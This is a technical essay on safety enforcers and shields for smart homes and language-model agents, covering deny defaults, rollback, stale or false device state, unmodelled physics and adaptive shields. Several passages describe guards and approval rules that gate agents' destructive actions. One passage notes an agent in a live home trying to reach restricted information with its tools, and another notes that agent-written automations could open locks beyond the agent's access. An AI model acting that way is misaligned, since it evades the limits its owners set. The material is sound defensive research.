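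The hot mixture then stays where it is, because PatrIoT can only allow or deny actions and can't open the drain itself. Yahyazadeh and colleagues don't report such a run, and how bad the result would be depends on the chemistry. Letting the water in might have been worse, since the furnace could have overflowed. By step 4 there may be no good choice left. A shield with rules for both level and temperature, and a model of how they change, would have intervened at step 2 and kept room for the cooling water.

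PatrIoT has a similar problem with its rule that guarded apps cannot close the water valve until the fire sprinkler has been off for five hours. If a fire is out after ten minutes but has cracked a pipe, the apps cannot stop the flood until that period has passed.

There is a good argument for blocking a command when in doubt. The present state satisfies the rules, and blocking the command appears to leave that state unchanged. If the command turns out to be harmless, the app can send it again later, whereas nobody can take back a delivered dose or a sent message.

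The argument for refusing doubtful commands works for a locked door, which will still be locked in an hour. It is weaker when the surroundings are changing, because the refusal then affects what happens next. If the enforcer refuses to open a cooling valve, the furnace gets hotter, and opening the valve ten minutes later may be too late. The induction behind the safety guarantee counts "do nothing" as one of the enforcer's choices, so it has to pass the same test as any other. A one-step check doesn't do this, because it tests only the state that would follow the command. Doubt is also likely to be greatest in emergencies, when sensors fail or disagree and unusual commands may be the right ones.

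A rough calculation shows how the default should vary. Let p be the probability that a command is wrong, A the loss from allowing a wrong command and B the loss from refusing a right one. Refusing has the lower expected loss if

`p × A > (1 − p) × B, that is, if p > B / (A + B)`

If unlocking the door wrongly costs $5,000 in stolen goods and refusing wrongly costs $20 in annoyance, the enforcer should refuse when there is more than a 0.4 percent chance that the command is wrong. If starting the sprinklers needlessly does $10,000 of damage and failing to start them loses a $300,000 house, it should refuse only when that chance is above 97 percent. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and this calculation leaves out the value of waiting for better information, but it does show that "deny" is a poor default for sprinklers. Engineers make the same choice in hardware when they decide whether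 a valve should spring open or shut in a power cut. They typically choose open for cooling water and shut for fuel.

### Rollback for devices

Some apps never repeat a command that failed. In *Transactuations*, Sengupta, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) describe a security app that sends a "sound alarm" command, then records the alarm as active. If radio interference destroys the command, the alarm stays silent, and the app won't try again when it next detects the intruder because its record shows the alarm ringing. The researchers analysed the code of 182 home apps and found that device failures or crashes could cause unintended effects in 99 of them, including exhaust fans that never start and doors that stay unlocked in an empty home.

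An enforcer that silently drops a command could cause the same fault. PatrIoT's guard on SmartThings covers only the call to the device. When it denies a call, it logs the denial and the app runs its next line, which may record the alarm as active. A denial that was right for a few seconds could then keep the alarm silent for much longer.

Databases solve a related problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or are all rolled back. Sengupta and colleagues adapted the idea but decided never to roll back a device, because a person may already have reacted to its change and because some actions, such as dispensing water, can't be reversed. Their system runs the app's logic before sending any commands, then sends them and waits for the devices to confirm. The developer chooses whether all, any one, or none of the devices must succeed. If too few confirm, the system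 restores the app's own variables and runs the developer's code for this case. An app that locks every door and then marks the home as safe would leave it unmarked if one lock failed. An enforcer could report its refusals as such failures, so that the app would at least have a correct record.

The system in *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does roll devices back. It runs routines, which are sequences of commands such as "close the window, then turn on the air conditioner". The user marks each command as required or optional. If a required command fails, SafeHome aborts the routine, returns the devices to their earlier states and informs the user. Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of commands, such as running the sprinklers for 15 minutes, cannot physically be undone. For these, SafeHome only turns the device off, unless the user has written an undo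 procedure.

Returning to an earlier state can be dangerous. One example routine turns off the outside lights, locks the doors and closes the garage at bedtime. If every command must succeed and the garage door jams, a rollback would unlock the house for the night. An enforcer would therefore have to check rollback commands like any others. *IoTRepair* (2020) reduces this risk by choosing, from several saved states, the one that best fits the current sensor readings. In its example, a presence sensor stuck at "home" would keep the door unlocked, but the rollback uses a motion sensor to determine that the door should be locked. The method fails if a device that has to move during the rollback is itself faulty.

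Developers of language-model agents face the same limits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field and finds it even rarer for effects outside the agent's own software. Another survey, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), describes a system called Planarian that records a compensating action for each remote change and replays them during a rollback. The survey notes that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

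The same survey reports that restoring an agent from a saved state can make it repeat an action that has already affected the outside world. Suppose an agent orders a dose, crashes and restarts from a copy saved just before the order. It has no record of the dose and may order another. One remedy, ACRFence, keeps a separate log of irreversible effects that is preserved through the restart, though someone still has to identify which effects to log. An enforcer must likewise keep its full trace when the agent is restored to an earlier state.

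### Learning what can be undone

Instead of asking a person to list irreversible actions, a learning program can estimate them from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) stores a number Φ(s, u) between 0 and 1 for each state s and action u. After the action, the program waits to see whether the system returns to s within K steps. It sets y to 1 if so and to 0 if not, and updates

`Φ(s, u) ← (1 − α) × Φ(s, u) + α × y`

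where α is a small learning rate. If conditions stay the same and the program tries the action often enough, Φ approaches the probability of returning within K steps. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, ten returns in a row raise it to about 0.83.

This number measures something slightly different from reversibility. Wetting a floor that takes three days to dry counts as irreversible if K covers only one day. An action also scores low if the learner could go back but never does. The more serious problem for a home is that a return only requires the observed states to match. Unlocking a door that someone always relocks will score close to 1, even if burglars regularly get in while it is unlocked. The program also has to try an action many times before the estimate is reliable, which makes the method unsuitable for actions involving medicine.

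*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that needs few labels from a supervisor. Once the learner enters an irreversible state, it remains in irreversible states, so the supervisor can label a long run by finding the first one. The supervisor labels the middle state of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten labels are enough to find the first irreversible state among 1,000. The method uses these labels to train a classifier, a program that recognises irreversible states, and gives the learner a lower reward in those states than it could receive anywhere else. The learner then avoids them more often, but unlike a shield, the method doesn't forbid the actions that lead to them.

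### Protection outside the enforcer's judgement

If no rule can separate good uses of a command from bad ones, the enforcer can ask a person. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), an agent that responds to attacks on computer networks, takes reversible measures by itself, such as isolating an email, but needs human authorisation for permanent ones, such as wiping data. It must also supply a script to reverse every action it proposes.

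Temporal logic can state exactly what an approval covers. For a medicine pump, with time in minutes, a policy author could write

`always ( dose → ( once[0, 5] approval and previously ( (not dose) since approval ) ) )`

The first condition makes an approval expire after five minutes. The second makes it valid for only one dose, because after a dose `(not dose) since approval` is false until someone approves again. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates this kind of guard on a small language model that handles simulated security incidents. The guard blocked a destructive step when approval was missing and when it was out of date. The paper reports only four runs and presents them as illustrations. Its design also prevents the model from supplying the approval itself, which would defeat the rule.

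Asking the user to confirm an action works badly if they are asleep or get too many requests. Mazhar and colleagues mention an earlier enforcer, ContexIoT, that consults the user about every action of interest. People who get such requests all day may start approving them without reading them. The system also needs a default for unanswered requests, so its designers must still determine whether refusing the action is safe.

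Hardware cut-offs work without a person or the enforcer. A thermal fuse melts at a fixed temperature and breaks the heater's circuit, and a relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set limit. An independent thermostat wired in series with the nursery heater would cut the heater's power at 80°F even if a command had bypassed the enforcer or the recorded temperature was wrong, so it still works when premise 1 or 2 fails. But each cut-off responds to only one quantity at one threshold. A fuse cannot distinguish a resident from a burglar, and a cut-off that stops a pump because its motor is too hot may also stop the cooling water.

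The owner can also withhold dangerous devices from an agent, as Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did in their live home. They also limited the agent to a set of commands for managing devices and automations, and gave it a temporary access token that the user could revoke at any time. When they asked it for information from the restricted part of the system, it tried to get the information with the tools it had and failed.

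Withholding a device means refusing every command to it, so the objections to blocking apply here too. An agent without access to the main valve can't shut it when a pipe bursts. Withholding may also be incomplete if the device is still connected to other software. In the home from the IoTGuard test, an agent with access only to the lights could have started the chain of apps that switched off the alarm. The agent in Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's study could also write working automations. Such an automation might later open a smart lock that the agent couldn't access directly, unless the platform applied the agent's restrictions to everything the agent wrote.

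## When the enforcer's record of the devices is wrong

An enforcer checks each command against its record of the devices' state, so a correct rule can still give the wrong verdict if that record is wrong. The second premise of the guarantee is that the record is never wrong.

### One lost event, two wrong verdicts

Suppose a garage has a main door to the street and an inner door to the kitchen, and the owner has two rules:

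`always ( unlock_inner → not garage_open )`

`always ( start_engine → garage_open )`

The first rule keeps anyone who walks in from the street out of the kitchen. The second stops the car's remote starter from filling a closed garage with exhaust fumes. A resident opens the main garage door by hand, but radio interference blocks the "garage door opened" event, so the enforcer's record still lists the door as closed.

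| Command | Enforcer's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock inner door | allow | deny |
| Start engine | deny | allow |

Here the mistaken refusal only delays a driver. If the enforcer had instead missed the event "garage door closed", it would allow the engine to start in a closed garage. When the door's position is uncertain, neither default is safe, because assuming "open" endangers the driver and assuming "closed" endangers the kitchen.

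Both errors last until the sensor's next report. If the sensor reports only changes, they may last until somebody closes the door. An error can last longer when a rule depends on past events. For example, PatrIoT's card-reader rule compares the number of granted entries with the number of unlatchings. If the enforcer misses one "access granted" event, its count of entries stays one too low, and the door won't unlatch for the last person to leave.

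### Late events, false reports and missing entries

An event that arrives two seconds late causes the same errors for two seconds. Late events can also arrive in the wrong order. If a door's "opened" event arrives after its "closed" event, the enforcer records the door as open until it next moves.

A device can also report a state it is not in. A lock might report "locked" because its motor has turned, even though the bolt has hit the door frame. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *ADF-EA* that a device may acknowledge a command without producing the intended effect. To confirm that a heater has reached its target, the system in one of their simulations requires three consecutive readings from a separate sensor, none more than 20 seconds old, and doesn't count the heater's own acknowledgement as evidence.

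Designers of most enforcers for connected homes assume that the enforcer's record of the devices is correct. Mazhar and colleagues assume that devices are tamper-proof, carry out commands and report their states accurately, and Yahyazadeh and colleagues exclude compromised devices and platforms. These enforcers therefore offer no protection against someone who deliberately makes a sensor give a false reading.

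IoTGuard and IoTSafe, another enforcer that runs alongside apps, build their records from app activity. Mazhar and colleagues point out that such records omit any event that triggers no app, so the enforcer can give wrong verdicts even while the home is in a safe state. IoTGuard missed the smoke report in the VetIoT tests for this reason. Maverick avoids the problem by receiving the devices' reports itself, and PatrIoT avoids it by reading device states from the platform.

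### Two commands checked against the same state

A record can be correct during a check and out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose a rule forbids running the heater and the air conditioner together, and both are off:

1. One app asks to turn on the heater. The enforcer reads "air conditioner off" and allows the command.
2. Before the heater starts, another app asks to turn on the air conditioner. The enforcer reads "heater off" and allows that too.
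3. Both commands run, and the rule fails.

Programmers call this a race between the time of check and the time of use. PatrIoT's lock prevents it by making apps take turns. EVA ICS and OpenHAB have built-in locks, but SmartThings doesn't, so Yahyazadeh and colleagues had to write a lock server for it. Apps contact the server over an encrypted connection, and it serves the oldest request first.

| Platform | Delay added by PatrIoT | Part due to the lock |
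|---|---|---|
| EVA ICS | 73 ms | 4 ms (5%) |
| OpenHAB | 89 ms | 9 ms (10%) |
| SmartThings | 248 ms | 121 ms (49%) |

The lock server also takes the lock back after a fixed time, so that an app that crashes can't block the others forever. This creates a small gap, because a slow app could lose the lock between its check and its command. The lock has no effect on people or on cloud services that bypass the instrumented apps. A resident can still press the air conditioner's button just after the enforcer has allowed the heater to turn on.

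Maverick updates its record only when a device reports a change, so taking turns doesn't help if the report comes too late. Suppose the heater takes a second to report that it is on. If "air conditioner on" arrives during that second, Maverick still has the heater recorded as off and allows the command. Mazhar and colleagues don't describe this case, but it follows from their design. Maverick would detect the violation once both devices had reported. But the only corrective action for this pair of rules in the tested policy is to drop a "turn on" command, so both devices would keep running.

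The enforcer could instead record the heater as "off or on" until the report arrives, and allow the air conditioner only if the rule would hold in both cases. Shields for delayed and partial observation use this idea.

### Shields for delayed observation

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, assume that every report arrives within a known number of steps. Their shield uses the last reported state and the commands sent since then to compute every state the system could be in now. It permits a command only if the controller can keep the rule satisfied from all of those states.

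The small tank from the discussion of shields overflows above level 5, and an open valve lets in 1 or 2 units per step. Suppose the level reports arrive one step late. The latest report is "level 0, valve open", and the valve is still open, so the level must now be 1 or 2. At level 1, "stay open" and "close" are both safe, but at level 2 only "close" is, so the shield permits only "close". If the level is really 1, the controller can't use "stay open", which a shield with up-to-date reports would have permitted.

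The table compares three sensors on a tank that starts empty with the valve closed. It assumes that the valve carries out every command and that the controller adds as much water as the shield permits.

| Level sensor | Longest time the valve can stay open at the start | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 2 or 3 steps | 4 or 5 |
| One step late | 2 steps | 4 or 5 |
| Fails after the start | 2 steps | 2, 3 or 4 |

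A late sensor reading slows filling but doesn't reduce how much water the tank can end up holding. The level doesn't change while the valve is closed, so after waiting one step the controller has an accurate reading and can open the valve again if there is room. If the sensor has failed, the shield has to count 2 units of inflow for each open step. After two such steps the level could be 4, and opening the valve again could cause an overflow. The shield then keeps the valve closed permanently, even if the tank is less than half full.

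Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in a simulation where a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps with one of their two methods for choosing replacement commands.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
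| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

They also tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier because the other car or the pedestrian could have moved further since the last observation. The shield prevented collisions in every scenario they tried. But the system occasionally reached a state where the shield had no permitted command, which breaks premise 4. They attribute this to rounding errors, since the shield's model divides positions and speeds into steps.

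Longer delays also make shields harder to compute, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the delay. To reduce this work, the algorithm first solves the problem for a delay of one step, discards every state from which the controller can't guarantee safety, and then moves on to two steps. The pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds to compute without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. These shields replace unsafe commands. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that develops the same method, also covers shields that offer a list of safe commands in advance.

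### Shields for partial observation

Late reports eventually arrive, but some facts may never be directly observable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that keeps a set of every state consistent with the commands and observations so far. After each command, the program replaces every state in the set with its possible successors, then deletes those that don't fit the new observation.

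The safe region must consist of sets of possible states instead of single states. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look alike. Only "left" is safe in the first, and only "right" is safe in the second. Each corridor belongs to the ordinary safe region, but a controller that can't tell them apart has no safe command. The shield therefore permits a command only if the resulting set is also in the safe region for every possible next observation. This problem doesn't arise in the tank, because "close" is safe in every state of its safe region.

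The number of sets can be enormous. Even the small tank's 12 states form 4,095 non-empty sets. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which introduced the method behind these shields, reports that it can handle models with billions of sets. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the controller can't observe the state directly.)

For rules that only forbid certain states, the model must include every transition that can really happen, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. Extra transitions can only make the shield stricter. Carr and colleagues also gave learners the set of possible states without a shield. The learners still made unsafe choices, because the set describes where the system may be now but not where a command could lead.

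In the garage, an enforcer that has no record of whether the main door is open would have to refuse both commands. It would also have to detect that its information was incomplete, but it gets no signal when an event is lost. The delayed shields don't solve this, since they assume that every report arrives in order and within the time limit. It would help if the sensor reported every minute, even when nothing had changed, because the enforcer could then allow for the door being either open or closed whenever a report was overdue.

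A false report is harder to handle. If the model allows a jammed lock to report "locked", the enforcer can't use that report to rule out an unlocked door. It needs other evidence, such as a second sensor, before it can permit a command that depends on the door being locked.

### Stale commands from language-model agents

A language-model agent can take several seconds to turn a request into a command, which leaves more time for the devices to change. *HearthNet* describes a system that checks for such changes before a command reaches a device. A root agent receives the user's request and divides it among manager agents, each responsible for certain devices. Another agent, which can't issue commands, records what happens in a shared repository in Git, a version-control system that gives every saved version a unique identifier.

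A manager's message can identify which version of the record the manager relied on. Before any device changes state, the root agent compares that version with the latest one and checks the request against a policy. If the root agent approves the request, it issues a permit called a lease, which specifies the manager, the device, the operation, the allowed range of settings, the version of the record and an expiry time. The software that controls the device rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired, outdated or meant for something else.

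In a demonstration, a manager crashed, restarted and tried to repeat a command from before the crash. Other agents had changed the home in the meantime, so the root agent rejected the command, and the manager had to read the current record and ask again. The system rejected all five stale commands and all five invalid leases in the test, with no false rejections. Checking a lease nearly always took less than 0.01 milliseconds, while carrying out a request took a median of 8 seconds.

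The test involved four agents and about ten devices. Because the comparison only matches identifiers, five trials of each kind are enough to show that it works, but they don't show that the record matches the actual state of the devices. If someone turns off a lamp by hand and no report reaches the repository, the version stays the same and a command based on the old state counts as fresh. *HearthNet* also assumes that agents may crash but are otherwise honest.

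Li and colleagues check the state of the devices more directly. Their system, ADF-EA, has a contract for each thing a device can do. The contract lists the conditions for using the device, the intended effect, the evidence needed to confirm that effect, and what the agent may do if something goes wrong. Even after confirming an effect, ADF-EA checks that it still holds before allowing a command that depends on it.

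In their example, an agent has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close it again. What the agent may do next depends on what has happened:

- If the cabinet failed to open and an observation confirms this, the agent may try again if the contract permits it.
- If the cabinet opened but has since closed, the agent may reopen it before putting the object inside.
- If the agent has put the object inside but has no evidence that this worked, it may look again or stop, but it may not repeat the action.
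- If the cabinet is still open, ADF-EA rejects another "open" command as redundant.

The ban on repeating an uncertain action matters most when the action is irreversible. Suppose an agent orders a dose from a medicine pump and no confirmation arrives. Repeating the order could cause an overdose if the dose was delivered, but doing nothing leaves the patient untreated if it wasn't. Li and colleagues prove that if no observation can distinguish the two cases, no controller can guarantee that it will never give a double dose, never falsely report success and always eventually complete the treatment.

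In three runs of the cabinet task in a household simulator, the cabinet closed after the agent had opened it. ADF-EA blocked the agent from putting the object inside but allowed it to reopen the cabinet, and all three runs succeeded. In three other runs, the agent put the object in, but ADF-EA never received evidence of it. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually gave up with the cabinet still open. As with the tank whose sensor had failed, missing information left the task unfinished.

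A larger comparison used 17 test conditions with faults such as missing, outdated or misattributed evidence. The task could properly be completed in 14 of them. ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls are earlier methods for checking an agent's actions, and "direct" means sending commands without these checks.

| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with adequate evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
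| Commands sent in violation of the task's rules | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repetitions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

The results show that ADF-EA handles the faults it was designed for. They are weaker evidence that it is better in general, because Li and colleagues chose the conditions, wrote their own versions of the two rival methods and ran each condition once per method. All their tests used simulated devices. In a separate test of six new tasks, ADF-EA represented one task incorrectly and failed to start it, while the other three methods completed it.

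ADF-EA doesn't eliminate the race between check and use. Its proofs assume that it is informed of any relevant change before relying on the old state, or that the device guarantees that nothing changes between the observation and the action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real devices would need protection during that interval. The garage's inner door could have some protection if its lock were wired directly to a sensor on the main door and stayed locked unless the sensor showed the main door closed.

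## Physical behaviour missing from the model

Even with a perfect record of its devices, an enforcer must still predict the result of each command. The third premise of the guarantee is that the enforcer's model covers every possible next state. Unmodelled dynamics, meaning physical behaviour absent from the model, break this premise. They are common in homes because most home enforcers, like Maverick, predict only the new state of the device a command addresses.

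### Four gaps

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Continuing effects | A heater keeps warming the room after it goes off |
| Effects on other devices | A robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor |
| Joint effects | Two heaters warm a room faster than one |
| Change over time | A valve closes more slowly as it wears |

*IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) describes an enforcer that addresses all of these except change over time. Its example of a continuing effect involves a policy that turns off the heaters in an infant's room when the temperature exceeds 82°F. The heaters turn off, but the room can still reach 85°F and stay there for about half an hour.

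In an experiment in a test apartment, a malicious app kept the heaters on, and the policy was to turn off all heating at 80°F. The enforcer acted about 11 minutes late, when the room had reached 82.4°F. The temperature still rose to 84°F after the heaters were off, and the room stayed hot for up to 75 minutes. Of the 4 degrees above the limit, 2.4 came from the late reaction and 1.6 from the warming that continued after the heaters were off.

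The reaction was late because cheap sensors report rarely to save battery. The two that Ding and colleagues cite report every 8 to 10 minutes at best and every hour at worst. A more sensitive sensor costs $179, and its battery lasts two days.

A burglar who controls only a home's robot vacuum and heater can get a window opened while nobody is home, even though a policy forbids it. The burglar starts the vacuum, and its movement triggers a motion sensor. One app then sets the home to "occupied", so the policy no longer applies. The heater warms the room above 85°F, and another app opens the window. The enforcer wrongly records the home as occupied, which breaks premise 2, because its model omits the physical link between the vacuum and the motion sensor.

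### Finding real interactions by experiment

IoTSafe starts with a list of candidate interactions, in which one device might affect a sensor that triggers another. An analyst can produce such a list from the apps' code and descriptions, but many of the candidates are wrong. A heater doesn't affect a thermometer in a different room, for example, and matching words in app descriptions even linked heaters to smoke sensors. IoTSafe therefore tests the devices themselves:

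1. It records how much each sensor's readings vary when nothing changes.
2. It turns on one device and leaves the others off.
3. It waits for new reports from the sensors in the room. For slow quantities such as temperature and humidity, it then turns the device off and waits for another report, to detect continuing effects.
4. If a reading has changed by more than its normal variation, it records an interaction.

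Tests that can't disturb each other, such as tests of a lamp and a heater or of devices in separate rooms, run at the same time. In the largest set-up, a three-room apartment with 33 devices and 21 apps, this reduced testing time from 215 minutes to 120.

Ding and colleagues report 130 candidates and 39 real interactions in that apartment. This doesn't mean that 39 of the 130 were real, because 17 of the 39 were missing from the list of candidates. Their counts for each physical quantity indicate that the tests confirmed only 22 candidates, which leaves 108 false ones. (They give 91, apparently by subtracting 39 from 130.)

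False candidates would only make an enforcer too strict. The 17 missing interactions matter more for premise 3, because a model built from the list would have left them out. They included a coffee machine affecting the humidity and a television affecting a light sensor. In the burglary, IoTSafe can detect that the vacuum sets off the motion sensor, but the resident still has to add a condition that the home must not switch to "occupied" while the vacuum is running.

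Ding and colleagues exclude locks and sprinklers from testing because it would be too dangerous. IoTSafe therefore couldn't discover by experiment that fire sprinklers wet the floor. The resident would have to confirm that link, or IoTSafe would have to infer it from normal use, but sprinklers normally run only during a fire.

Even permitted tests can exceed a set limit. In one run, a humidifier raised the humidity to 98 percent in ten minutes. With a limit of 85 percent, IoTSafe stopped the test only at 88 percent, when a sensor reported that the humidity had passed the limit.

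### What 96 percent accuracy means

The tests also provide data for predicting slow changes. For a heater, IoTSafe uses the model

`temperature change = P × (t₂ − t₁) / β`

where P is the heater's power, t₂ − t₁ is how long it runs, and β combines the volume of the room with the density and heat capacity of air. A program fits the model to the test data by minimising the squared error and refits it as new reports arrive. If the predicted temperature breaks a policy, IoTSafe turns off the heater and warns the resident without waiting for the sensor. In a repeat of the malicious-app test, it turned the heaters off 18 minutes early and kept the room from overheating.

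Ding and colleagues claim that IoTSafe predicted risky situations with nearly 96 percent accuracy and prevented 53 of them under 36 policies. The figures come from 170 temperature reports in the three-room apartment, where they treated any reading above 80°F as risky.

| | Reading above 80°F | Reading of 80°F or below |
|---|---|---|
| IoTSafe predicted a violation | 53 | 8 |
| IoTSafe predicted no violation | 2 | 107 |

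IoTSafe predicted 53 of the 55 hot readings, which gives the 96 percent. Four of those warnings came up to three minutes late, and without them the share falls to 49 of 55, or 89 percent. The paper's other error rate, 7 percent, matches the 8 false alarms among 115 safe readings, although Ding and colleagues call it a false negative rate.

These results don't measure prevention by IoTSafe, because all 55 hot readings occurred. The evidence for prevention comes from case studies such as the malicious-app test, and the enforcement tests used only 14 of the 36 policies. The readings also aren't independent. A sensor that reports every 15 minutes produces five readings in a 75-minute hot spell, so the 55 readings could come from about a dozen hot spells.

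IoTSafe's temperature predictions are less accurate further ahead, with an average error of 1.0°F at 15 minutes, 1.5°F at 30 minutes and 3.3°F at 45 minutes. IoTSafe also has trouble with joint effects, because each test runs only one device and it has to infer what several do together. In a one-room set-up, it missed one violation out of 16 when a window was open while the heater was on. The model also leaves out the seasons, outdoor conditions and people, so a party on a sunny afternoon could make the room much hotter than predicted.

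### A safety margin for the nursery

The enforcer could instead turn the heater off earlier. The threshold has to leave room for the overshoot and for the rise between two reports:

`threshold = 82 − overshoot − heating rate × reporting interval`

This is the earlier inequality for the nursery, rearranged and with no delay before the heater responds. The overshoot in the infant's room was 85 − 82 = 3°F. The heating rate is an assumption. A rate of 0.15°F per minute matches an illustration by Ding and colleagues in which a heater takes a room from 70 to 73°F in 20 minutes. In their malicious-app test, the room warmed by 2.4°F in roughly 11 minutes, which suggests a faster rate of about 0.22°F per minute.

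| Reporting interval | Threshold at 0.15°F per minute | Threshold at 0.22°F per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 77.8°F | 77.2°F |
| 15 minutes | 76.75°F | 75.7°F |
| 60 minutes | 70.0°F | 65.8°F |

With hourly reports, the margin makes the heater almost useless. The app in the infant's room turns the heater on below 70°F, and the enforcer would have to turn it off again at 70°F or lower. A sensor that reports every 8 minutes would let the room reach a comfortable temperature under the same rule.

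Other gaps in the model can still use up the margin. A second heater of the same kind would double the heating rate and probably the overshoot, so the threshold would have to fall to 82 − 6 − 4.5 = 71.5°F with 15-minute reports and the slower rate. One lost report doubles the interval between reports. If sunlight keeps warming the room after the heater has cooled, no heater threshold will help.

Prediction allows the heater to run longer, because the enforcer can estimate the temperature between reports instead of assuming the worst case. But it also needs a margin that covers the largest likely prediction error. Ding and colleagues publish only average errors, which aren't enough to determine the size of that margin.

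### When a shield's model is wrong

A shield looks further ahead, but it also relies on a model. In its model of the small tank, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 units of water per step. The shield therefore classifies level 3 with the valve open as safe, because "close" keeps the level within the limit of 5.

Suppose the water pressure rises at night and the real inflow can reach 3 units. At level 3, the shield sends "close", but 3 more units flow in before the valve moves, and the tank overflows at level 6 even though the shield worked as designed. The same error would affect the larger tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, which holds 100 litres. There, the shield allows the valve to open at up to 93 litres, and the valve must then stay open for three seconds. An inflow of 3 litres per second instead of 2 would bring the water to 102 litres.

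A change in water level that the model rules out may give warning before the overflow. If the small tank is at level 0 with the valve open, the shield permits "stay open", and the level could jump from 0 to 3, which the model treats as impossible. The shield's response to this jump depends on its design.

In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins when such a contradiction occurs. The game moves to a "paradise state", and the shield permits every command from then on. In the small tank, such a shield would stop protecting against overflow after the jump to level 3, just when the tank had proved more dangerous than expected. It would allow the valve to stay open, and if the valve did, the tank would overflow within three steps.

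The reason for this choice is mathematical. The shield only has to work in surroundings that fit the model. If contradictions counted as losses, the environment could win from any state by doing something the model rules out, and the safe region would be empty. But the installed enforcer need not follow the rule used to compute the safe region. An engineer could compute the shield this way and then replace the paradise state with a default command such as "close the valve".

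Corsi and colleagues define a shield that has no output for states outside its domain, so an engineer has to decide separately what happens in those states. Doing nothing may be the wrong default, as with the cooling water for the furnace.

An enforcer that measures often can limit the damage from a wrong model. Sarwar and colleagues compute the motion of two cars between clock ticks by assuming that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap after one second is 4 metres smaller than predicted. The enforcer can use the true gap for its next prediction, but by then it may have allowed an acceleration that it would have blocked with a correct model.

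### The cost of a wider model

An engineer who doubts the model can widen the range of physical behaviour it allows for. The table shows what happens to the small tank as the largest inflow in the model increases. The tank has 12 states with two commands each, so a shield could permit at most 24 combinations of state and command.

| Largest inflow per step | Highest level at which the valve may open | Combinations permitted (of 24) |
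|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 3 | 16 |
| 3 units | 2 | 12 |
| 4 units | 1 | 10 |
| 5 units | 0 | 8 |
| 6 units | never | 6 |

Allowing for 3 units prevents the overflow at night but removes a quarter of the permitted combinations, and allowing for 6 keeps the valve closed permanently. If the pressure is high on only one night a year, the shield blocks useful commands on all the other nights.

A wider model allows for more variation only in the kinds of behaviour that the engineer considered. For example, a model that allows for more inflow to a tank still won't include a second pipe that someone connects next year.

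### Shields that update their model

An adaptive shield starts with a cautious model and relaxes it as measurements arrive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a way to build such shields with a mathematical proof of safety. In their main example, a train has to stop before a certain point on the track. A basic shield with a fixed model lets the train accelerate only if

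`x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e`

where x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate, T the longest time between two checks and e the position it must not pass. The first three terms give the position after accelerating for T seconds, and the fourth is the distance needed to brake from the new speed.

In the adaptive version, the train's acceleration can differ from the one the controller requests. A request for acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps bounds on both constants and calculates with the weakest braking those bounds allow.

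The bounds can have a large effect. For example, a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and one second between checks, ignoring uncertainty about how fast it speeds up. If the brakes work perfectly, the train may accelerate until it is 241 metres from the stopping point. If the shield can rely on only half the braking rate, the distance is about 462 metres. Once measurements show that at least 80 percent is available, the distance falls to about 296 metres.

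Measurements contain noise, so each bound has a small probability of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the operator accepts, such as one in a million. Each new bound uses part of this budget, and when too little is left for another update, the shield keeps its current bounds. Averaging independent measurements divides the allowance for noise by the square root of their number, so a bound based on 100 measurements needs a tenth of the allowance of a bound based on one.

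The program may not choose measurements by their values, because it could then keep only those that make the brakes appear more effective than they are. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Designers must also prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and that some command is always available (premise 4).

The proof still holds only if the real train fits one of the models in an assumed family. In the example, θ and φ are constant, so the shield only tightens its bounds on them. If the brakes weaken as they heat up or wear out, the true θ can fall below a lower bound that was correct an hour earlier, and the shield cannot loosen that bound.

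The framework could also represent brake wear with a bound that weakens over time until the next measurement. Feng and colleagues treat track slope similarly in another example. The slope is unknown and varies with position, but it can't change faster than a given rate, so a bound measured at one place becomes less precise as the train moves on. To do the same for brakes, an engineer would have to know how fast they can wear.

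*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to track changes in hidden quantities such as friction. Before the system runs, the method trains a set of functions that can be combined to describe many kinds of motion. While the system runs, the method uses recent transitions to calculate the weight of each function. The shield then predicts the results of several possible commands and rejects any that would bring the system too close to an unsafe state.

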